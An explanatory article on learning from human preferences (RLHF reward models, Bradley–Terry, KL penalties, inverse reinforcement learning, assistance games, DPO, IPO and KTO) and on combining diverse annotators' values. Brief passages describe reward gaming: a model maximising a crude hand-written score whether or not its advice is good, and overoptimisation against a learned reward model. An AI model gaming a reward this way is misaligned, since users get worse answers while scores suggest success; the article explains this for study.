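# Learning Reward Functions or Learning Directly from Preferences, and Combining the Values of Many Users

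## Values, preferences, rewards and policies

A language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is first trained to predict text, using a very large body of writing. This makes it good at continuing a passage plausibly, but a plausible continuation is often not what someone with a question wants. Developers therefore train the model further on human judgements about its answers. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns the judgements into a scoring function and then trains the model to score well. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) called RLHF the primary strategy at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Other methods train the model directly on the judgements, without a scoring function. Under either approach, the people who judge may want different things.

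In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used 60 everyday prompts to survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In one prompt, an unmarried couple who live together ask a chatbot how they should handle money. The researchers prepared three answers. The first advises separate finances, to preserve personal freedom. The second advises pooling everything and deciding together, for the sake of the relationship and the household. The third recommends separate accounts for personal spending and a joint account for shared costs. It would be hard to call any of these wrong. Participants chose among these three and a fourth answer, the default output of Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

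Zhang and colleagues analysed in detail the prompts that contrasted traditional with secular values and security with self-expression. On these prompts, people's choices varied widely within every country but differed little between countries. However, the main analysis leaves out cases where people picked the model's default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%.

*Annotators* are the people whose judgements go into training, and *users* are the far larger group whom the finished system serves. By Zhang and colleagues' count, HH, an older public dataset of judgements about helpful and harmless answers, has 169,352 comparisons from only 115 annotators, with one annotator per prompt. Their own dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,603 annotators. If HH's 115 annotators leaned towards pooled finances, training on their judgements would push the advice to all users in that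 direction.

A *policy* is the rule by which a system acts. For a language model, it is the probability the model gives each response *y* to a prompt *x*, written π(y|x). For example, a policy might answer the couple's question with the mixed answer 70% of the time, the separate answer 20% and the pooled answer 10%. These figures are invented, and they treat each kind of answer as one exact string of text. The *reference policy* is the model before preference training. A *reward function* gives each response a number, r(x, y), and higher numbers mean better responses. A *reward model* is a trained network that estimates such a function from human judgements.

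The basic data are *comparisons*, each recording that one person preferred one response to another for the same prompt. An annotator who picks the mixed answer out of four supplies three comparisons, one against each of the others. A comparison doesn't include the person's reason, and it usually doesn't measure how strong the preference was. It also can't show that the person wanted an answer that wasn't offered. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want religious or secular comfort, but annotators can express that difference only if they are shown both kinds of reply. When Zhang and colleagues drew four ordinary samples from a model, the set included an answer leaning towards traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over the models they tested. The figure rose to 60% when they asked a model for four answers with diverse values in a single request.

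### What people value, prefer and choose

Writers on AI often use "values" and "preferences" interchangeably. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. The terms are worth distinguishing because the training data record choices, not values or preferences directly.

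A *value* is a standard that a person would cite as a reason. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) takes a more exact definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, that values are criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. In the paper's example, you are picking a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend, and you want it to be open and to allow the intimacy you care about in friendship. Intimacy is a value here, but being open is not, because it is only a means to the evening. In the couple's case, "each of us should stay independent" and "we should face things as a team" are both values. Annotators sometimes state such standards. In Community Alignment, 44% of the comparisons come with explanations, and one annotator praised an answer for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace".

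A *preference* is a person's ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as "A prefers X to Y". People use the word more loosely in everyday speech, and Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates four senses of it. In the least demanding sense, a diner offered soup or salad "prefers" whichever she orders. Hausman argues that economists should instead mean a *total comparative evaluation*, which ranks the options in light of every consideration the person thinks relevant. Making one takes work because the considerations can conflict. Someone who values both independence and teamwork has to decide how much each counts before she can rank the three answers about money.

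A *choice* is the act of picking something on one occasion, whereas a preference, at least on the view Hausman defends, is a state of mind. (Some economists reject the distinction and treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in choices.) People's choices can differ from their preferences even when they choose carefully. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs of responses again, with their earlier answers hidden. Over 75 comparisons, they favoured the same response 68% of the time. The sample was small, and agreement was lower where participants had first called one response only slightly better. Many of their rankings were probably faint or absent, so that their choices recorded a passing reaction. This is more likely than that their considered rankings changed in about a third of cases within three days.

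Inferring a value from a choice is harder still. Two annotators may both pick the pooled answer, one out of a belief in shared commitment and the other because that paragraph was better written. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ordering records what a person ranks higher but not why. A person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Instructions to annotators don't remove the problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Choices still provide some evidence of values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes the moderate position that people construct preferences from their values, norms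 and reasons, so preferences carry information about values but should not themselves be the target of alignment.

### Two routes to a policy

Developers collect thousands of clicks because it is hard to write down a formal definition of a good answer. In chess they can write the reward by hand, because the rules define a win. For the couple's question, a hand-written reward might check that the answer mentions a joint account, runs to a sensible length and avoids rude words. A model trained to maximise that score would do all three whether or not its advice was any good. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that judgements of quality rest on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs that people cannot put into formal terms, though they can recognise a good answer fairly easily. Some developers do write principles in ordinary prose. In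 constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model reads such principles and judges which of two answers fits them better, which again produces a set of comparisons.

One way to train a policy from human judgements is to learn a reward first. Annotators compare responses, and the developer trains a reward model whose scores predict their choices. The policy then generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely. In this second stage, the reward model replaces the annotators, including on prompts that no annotator saw. RLHF, in the strict sense, refers to this two-stage method.

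The other approach, *direct preference learning*, uses the same comparisons to train the language model itself, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the reference policy as the baseline. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023.

### Turning choices into numbers

A comparison says only that one response won. To get from wins to rewards, a developer needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It holds that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

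P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. If it is higher by 2, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.135), or 88%. Each further unit multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7, so the curve flattens near certainty and never reaches it. Only the gap between rewards affects the probability, so adding 10 to every reward leaves it unchanged, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

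Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. If annotators favour the pooled answer over the mixed one in 73% of comparisons, the fitted rewards should differ by about 1. That 73% could arise because every annotator is unsure and picks the pooled answer roughly three times in four, or because 73% of annotators always pick it and the rest never do. The fitted gap is the same in both cases. As Halpern and colleagues observe, standard practice treats conflicting judgements as noisy readings of one shared truth, which is accurate in the first case but not the second.

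The difference can show up in the data. Suppose 73% of annotators rank pooled above mixed above separate, and the other 27% hold the reverse ranking. Pooled then beats mixed, and mixed beats separate, each by 73 to 27. Under Bradley–Terry, each result implies a reward gap of about 1, so the gap between pooled and separate should be about 2, and pooled should win about 88% of the time. But pooled also beats separate by 73 to 27, because the same 73% prefer it. No set of three rewards reproduces all three figures, so the fitted rewards will be a compromise among them.

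### Why training limits how far the policy moves

With a reward in hand, the obvious step is to train the policy to earn as much of it as possible. Developers nearly always hold back, and they do so by penalising distance from the reference policy. The measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a given prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where π_ref is the reference policy and the sum runs over all responses. In words, it is the average, over the responses the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes them. It equals zero when the two policies are identical and is positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping the two policies generally changes the result.

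The invented reference policy above gives the mixed answer 70% of the time, the separate answer 20% and the pooled answer 10%. A policy that changes these to 50%, 30% and 20% has a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.09. The divergence is log(1/0.7), or 0.36, for a policy that always gives the mixed answer, and log(1/0.1), or 2.30, for one that always gives the pooled answer. It is large when a policy concentrates on a response the reference model rarely produced, and infinite when a policy gives any probability to a response the reference model would never produce.

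Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. A larger *KL coefficient* β keeps the policy closer to the reference. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity.) Suppose the pooled answer has a reward 2 higher than the mixed one. A policy that always gives the pooled answer then has an average reward 2 higher than one that always gives the mixed answer, but its divergence is also 1.95 higher. Its reward minus the KL penalty is therefore about 0.05 higher at β = 1 and about 1.9 lower at β = 2.

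The penalty is useful because a reward model is trained on a sparse sample of comparisons, often between responses similar to those the reference policy produces, and its scores are less reliable the further a response is from that sample. The penalty also helps to preserve fluent writing and some variety, whereas training without it may settle on a few high-scoring stock answers. It also limits the damage from small mistakes, because when the penalty is weak, even a slight gap in reward can move a lot of probability from one response to another, as Halpern and colleagues point out. DPO has no explicit reward model, but its training formula contains the same β and reference policy.

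Two questions remain. First, what does a developer gain or lose by learning a reward function and then training the policy on it, instead of training the policy directly on the same comparisons? Second, how does each method handle the disagreement between the 73 annotators and the 27 when both groups' choices reflect their real preferences?

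## Learning a reward function and then optimising it

Researchers began learning reward functions from people's behaviour more than twenty years before ChatGPT. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes observed behaviour, assumes it is optimal or nearly so, and searches for a reward function that would make it so. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

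The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains the idea with self-driving cars. To write the reward by hand, a developer would have to list everything that matters on the road and decide how much weight to give each item, such as how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. With inverse reinforcement learning, the developer records people driving and estimates the weights from the recordings.

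Learning a reward function is more complicated than copying the driver's actions. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say a reward function is more useful when the machine has to outperform the human, work in a new environment or be interpretable. A policy copied from a British driver would keep left even in France, where that is dangerous. A reward function that penalises collisions would lead a car to keep left in Britain and right in France.

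### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal. Call the driver's observed action in each state *a*₁. Her behaviour is optimal if, for every other action *a*,

(P_a₁ − P_a) (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another after action *a*, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R gives the total discounted reward the driver can expect from each state if she keeps acting as observed. The condition therefore requires her action to lead to states that are, on average, at least as good as those any alternative would lead to.

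If every state has the same reward, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds whatever the driver did, so even steering into a wall would count as optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem *degeneracy* and used heuristics to choose among the many rewards that fit. They favoured rewards under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin, and rewards that are zero in most states. This gives a single answer, but the driver's real reward may not have these properties.

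Sometimes the developer doesn't need to know the real reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assumed that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from the car ahead. Their algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. This is enough to match the expert on the same task, but it doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward would give good results on different roads.

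The ambiguity is worse if the person makes mistakes. Suppose a driver brakes late at every red light. She may enjoy hard braking, or she may dislike it and misjudge distances. Armstrong and Mindermann describe such cases with a *planner*, a function that turns a person's reward into behaviour and contains all of that person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner outputs the observed behaviour for every reward function.

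Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones, because some of these are among the simplest. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. In one absurd explanation, the driver wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, late braking included. She may also want to avoid all of those actions and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants. A program that already describes her behaviour needs only a few more lines of code to express any of these. A sensible explanation needs much more, because human error is complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect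 seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

For every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, there is another of about the same length in which she wants the exact opposite and plans in a way that defeats her own aims. A machine that adopted this second explanation would work against her in everything.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, and program length depends on the programming language. But the basic ambiguity exists whichever explanations are longer. More observation doesn't remove it, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows exactly how the person behaves. People nevertheless read each other's goals fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and they conclude that developers have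 to build in such assumptions.

The usual assumption about how people choose is *noisy rationality*: they pick each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its value. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called a method of this kind the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning. With two options, noisy rationality is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF therefore also depends on the normative assumption that people's mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap in reward grows. If annotators consistently pick confident answers that they would reject after checking the facts, the fitted reward will include confidence as something they value.

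### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function by observing her behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot adopt that reward as its own. First, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning shouldn't end up wanting coffee itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

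They proposed what researchers now often call an *assistance game*, in which two players, a human and a robot, both receive the human's reward. That reward depends on a parameter θ, which the human knows. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. Each player sees the other's actions, and the robot updates its probabilities during the game. Because the players share one reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns.

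In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was choosing this way would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her turn is worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

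Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot learned a better policy from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that collected the most reward. This supports the theory, but the simulation involved no real people, who may be worse at choosing what to demonstrate.

Assistance games are hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational, which made it possible to solve larger problems. The method still assumes that the human knows θ and that θ stays fixed. These are strong assumptions, because people in the small experiment described earlier often failed to repeat their own choices after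 three days.

In these games, once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise the average of the rewards it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. So optimising a single reward function, as RLHF does, isn't necessarily a mistake if that function equals this average. But a robot that can still learn may do better by asking before it acts.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

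Many tasks are hard to demonstrate. Few people could steer every joint of a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons of this kind to learn a reward function. They described their method as a special case of an assistance game, in which the human can act only by stating preferences.

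A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or said she couldn't compare them. The researchers fitted a reward function to these answers with the Bradley–Terry model, treating a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people make some errors even when one clip is plainly better. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on the current reward estimate, and the policy's new behaviour supplied more clips to compare.

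On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons produced behaviour nearly as good as training on the true reward did. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the learned reward worked better than the game's own score, apparently because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with human feedback, so small differences mean little. They also trained the backflip, which had no existing reward function, with 900 comparisons they made themselves in under an hour.

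"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" found that comparisons had to continue during training. When all the comparisons came at the start, the system sometimes learned in Pong to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long volleys. The early comparisons covered only early behaviour, so the reward estimate was poor for later behaviour.

### RLHF for language models

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the full pipeline to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and some sent in by OpenAI's customers. The resulting model became the reference policy.

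The team then sampled between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 other prompts, and contractors ranked them. A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. To make the reward model, the team took the imitating model, removed its final layer, which produces text, and trained it to produce a single number instead. For each comparison, training reduces the *logistic loss*

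loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the response the annotator preferred, y_l is the other one and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the preferred response already has a reward 2 higher, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If its reward is 2 lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Each training step pushes the two rewards apart in proportion to the probability of the choice the annotator didn't make, so surprising choices change the model most.

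In the last stage, the policy answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored the answers without human labels. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the policy in small steps. The team subtracted a penalty from each score, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the new policy's probability for the answer to the reference policy's. On average, this penalty equals β times the KL divergence. The team also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the policy had become worse at tasks such as reading comprehension and translation.

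Annotators preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good behaviour. Annotators even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. These figures measure the effect of the whole training process. Imitation alone made a large difference, and reinforcement learning added to it.

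The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose comparisons it had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. Both figures are close to the rate at which two annotators agreed with each other, about 73%. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

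### The policy that RLHF aims at

The objective in that last stage, reward minus β times KL, has an exact solution. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The reward r(y) equals β times the log of e^(r(y)/β), so both terms fit inside one logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ) ]

The expression π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) isn't a policy, because its values don't generally add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), turns it into one:

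π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to maximise is then β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). Z doesn't depend on π, so the maximum is where the KL divergence is zero, which makes π\* the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, includes this derivation, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps.

Suppose three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each with probability 1/3. At β = 1, the factors e^(r/β) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The equal reference probabilities cancel, so dividing each factor by 11.11 gives the new policy's probabilities. At β = 0.5, the factors are 54.6, 7.39 and 1.

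| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The average reward is 1 under the reference policy, 1.58 at β = 1 and 1.85 at β = 0.5. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.66 at β = 0.5, so lowering β from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.27 to the average reward but more than doubles the divergence.

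The formula also shows how much the reference policy still affects the trained policy. Training multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. In the couple's case, the invented reference policy was seven times as likely to give the mixed answer as the pooled one. If the pooled answer's reward is 2 higher and β = 1, training multiplies its odds by 7.39, which makes the two answers about equally likely. So even if annotators clearly favour the pooled answer, about half the couples who get one of these two answers will get the mixed one. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

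Researchers also interpret the formula as a case of Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues treat the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. In this interpretation, the penalty helps define the target because it incorporates the starting belief.

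Developers can't compute π\* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 pieces. Reinforcement learning instead uses samples to move the policy towards π\*, and how close it gets depends on the network and on how well training goes.

### What a separate reward model makes possible

Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more behaviour than people could watch, and a reward model can supply them. Christiano and colleagues estimated that their learned reward cut the need for human feedback about a thousandfold. But because a reward model can score any response, training can find responses that it scores too highly. Further training then makes the responses worse, which is known as overoptimisation.

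A reward model is also useful outside the training run it was built for. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to decide how long to train the imitating model. Prediction error on held-out text, the usual measure, stopped improving after one pass through the data, but reward scores and human ratings kept improving. They also used the reward model to compare texts to put in front of GPT-3's prompts, after two of them had each spent an hour looking for the best one. A developer can also reuse the reward model to train again with a different β or a newer language model.

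Developers can test a reward model before using it to train a policy. They can check its predictions against new annotators' preferences, as Ouyang and colleagues did, or compare its scores for two answers that differ only in length or politeness. These tests fall short of the interpretability that Armstrong and Mindermann mention as a reason to learn rewards. In the driving example, a developer can read the weight on pedestrians directly, whereas InstructGPT's reward model has six billion parameters and outputs one number without reasons.

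Finally, developers can add rewards together. For example, they can combine a learned reward for clear writing with a program that checks whether code runs, or with a reward derived from written principles. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says DPO's main downside is that it can learn only from preference data, whereas reinforcement learning works with any reward.

Separate rewards also make some trade-offs easier to change. During InstructGPT's training, annotators put helpfulness to the user first, while in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. With only one reward model, the team would have needed new comparisons to change that balance, whereas separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness would have let them change a weight instead. Suppose answer A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and answer B scores 1 and 2.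 With equal weights, B wins by 3 to 2. If helpfulness counts three times as much, A wins by 6 to 5.

The data don't determine how to weight the reward models. In each model, a gap of 1 between two answers means that annotators pick the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. The gap measures how reliably annotators tell the answers apart, not how much the difference matters. They might spot a small lapse in politeness almost every time and a dangerous error in medical advice only slightly more often than chance. Adding the two scores with equal weights would then favour a polite answer with the dangerous error over a correct answer that is slightly impolite.

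## Learning a policy directly from preferences

In the second stage of RLHF, an exact formula gives the best policy for any reward function. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses this formula in reverse to work out the reward function for which a given policy would be best. A developer can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the best policy for one prompt:

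π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second step solves for the reward. Dividing by π_ref(y), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r(y) = β log[ π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β log Z

This doesn't look like progress, because Z is still a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and β log Z is the same for every response to the prompt. The third step therefore substitutes the gap into Bradley–Terry, and Z cancels:

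P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log[ π\*(A) / π_ref(A) ] − β log[ π\*(B) / π_ref(B) ] )

The chance of a human choice now depends only on two policies. The fourth step replaces the unknown π\* with the policy in training and adjusts it to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. For each comparison, this means reducing

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ] − β log[ π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ] )

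where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. This is the same logistic loss that trains a reward model, with β times a log ratio in place of the reward. It takes four numbers to compute: the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference policy. A language model can supply these by reading the two texts, so it doesn't need to generate anything during training.

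In the earlier example with three responses, the rewards were 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy gave each response a probability of 1/3, and β was 1. Someone who knew only the two policies could calculate the reward gaps as follows.

| Response | Reference policy | Best policy | Ratio | β × log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.665 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
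| C | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.27 | −1.31 |

The gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1, as in the original rewards. Each recovered reward is lower than the original by 1.31, which is the β log Z that cancelled above. The policy for β = 0.5 gives the same gaps, because its log ratios are twice as far apart and the formula halves them.

### What a training step does

Write r̂(y) for β times the log ratio of the policy to the reference policy. For each comparison, DPO moves the network's parameters in the direction

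β · σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) · [ ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) ]

where ∇ stands for the direction that raises a quantity fastest. The part in square brackets pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected response's probability down. As in reward-model training, the factor before it is the probability that the current r̂ values give to the choice the annotator didn't make, so the comparisons that the policy currently gets wrong count most. In the experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization*, leaving this factor out could make the model's text degenerate.

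Most responses to a prompt win some comparisons and lose others. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a training step makes a response more likely if the response wins more often in the data than the current r̂ values predict, and less likely if it wins less often. Their result does not account for how a network's parameters link one response to another, and these links are important.

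DPO's derivation also assumes a suitable reference policy, ideally the model that generated the compared responses. Developers who use a public dataset may not have that model, so *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends first training a model to imitate the preferred responses and using it as the reference.

### The reward inside the policy

r̂ is the policy's *implicit reward*, the reward for which that policy would be optimal. Any policy has one, given β and a reference policy, however it was produced. A developer can use it to score new responses, as with a separate reward model. According to *SAIL* (2026), a paper on training image generators, some methods use a DPO-trained model this way to label further comparisons without outside annotators.

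In principle, writing rewards in this form loses no generality, because for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward has exactly the same differences between responses to each prompt. But a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't represent every policy.

DPO also relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. In the earlier example, 73% of annotators rank pooled above mixed above separate and 27% hold the reverse ranking, so no set of rewards fits all three pairs. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit gives neighbouring answers rewards about 0.68 apart. It predicts that 66% of annotators prefer pooled to mixed, 66% prefer mixed to separate and 80% prefer pooled to separate, whereas the true share is 73% for each pair. With β = 1 and the earlier invented reference policy, DPO would keep the probability of the mixed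 answer at about 70%, raise that of the pooled answer from 10% to 20% and cut that of the separate answer from 20% to 10%.

Changing the numbers generally wouldn't help, because a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of groups, even if each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't solve the problem of disagreement.

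### Unanimous comparisons and IPO

Another problem with Bradley–Terry is that it needs an infinite reward gap when annotators prefer A to B every time, because the logistic function never reaches 1. DPO can then always reduce its loss by making B less likely. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimum gives B zero probability however large β is.

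Annotators in a small sample often all agree even when the wider population is divided. If 80% of people prefer A, three random annotators will all pick A about half the time. The HH dataset has one annotator per prompt, so it can't record disagreement between annotators on the same prompt.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed *identity preference optimization* (IPO), which drops the Bradley–Terry link between choices and rewards. It rewards a response by its win rate, the chance that a person prefers it to a response drawn at random from a fixed policy. (*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes this as the win rate against the reference policy.) A win rate can't go above 1, so the KL penalty always retains some force. Algebra similar to DPO's leads to a squared loss:

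loss = ( log[ π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ] − log[ π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ] − 1/(2β) )²

For each comparison, IPO aims for a gap of 1/(2β) between the log ratios and penalises going past it. If the reference policy gives two responses, A and B, equally often and A always wins, DPO raises A's share to 100% for every β. IPO raises it to 51% when β = 10, 62% when β = 1 and 99% when β = 0.1, so the developer can still use β to control how far the policy moves.

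The experiments in the IPO paper confirm this behaviour in simulations with three or four possible responses, but they don't show that IPO makes a better chatbot. IPO still pools everyone's choices into one win rate, which doesn't distinguish a divided population from an unsure one.

### Single judgements and KTO

A user who gives an answer a thumbs up or down usually hasn't seen an alternative, so DPO and IPO can't use the judgement directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such data. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) is named after two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, the outcome is the log ratio ℓ = log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ], and the reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. With the default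 settings, the losses are

good response: 1 − σ( β(ℓ − z₀) )

bad response: 1 − σ( β(z₀ − ℓ) )

Training makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the policy's average change, z₀. If the policy moves away from the reference policy indiscriminately, z₀ also rises, so good responses gain little relative to it.

KTO draws fairly loosely on the psychology it is named after. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO weights good and bad labels equally by default, and Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good labels between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. Giving good labels more weight is the opposite of loss aversion, although they suggest that tasks such as preventing toxic language may call for more weight on bad examples.

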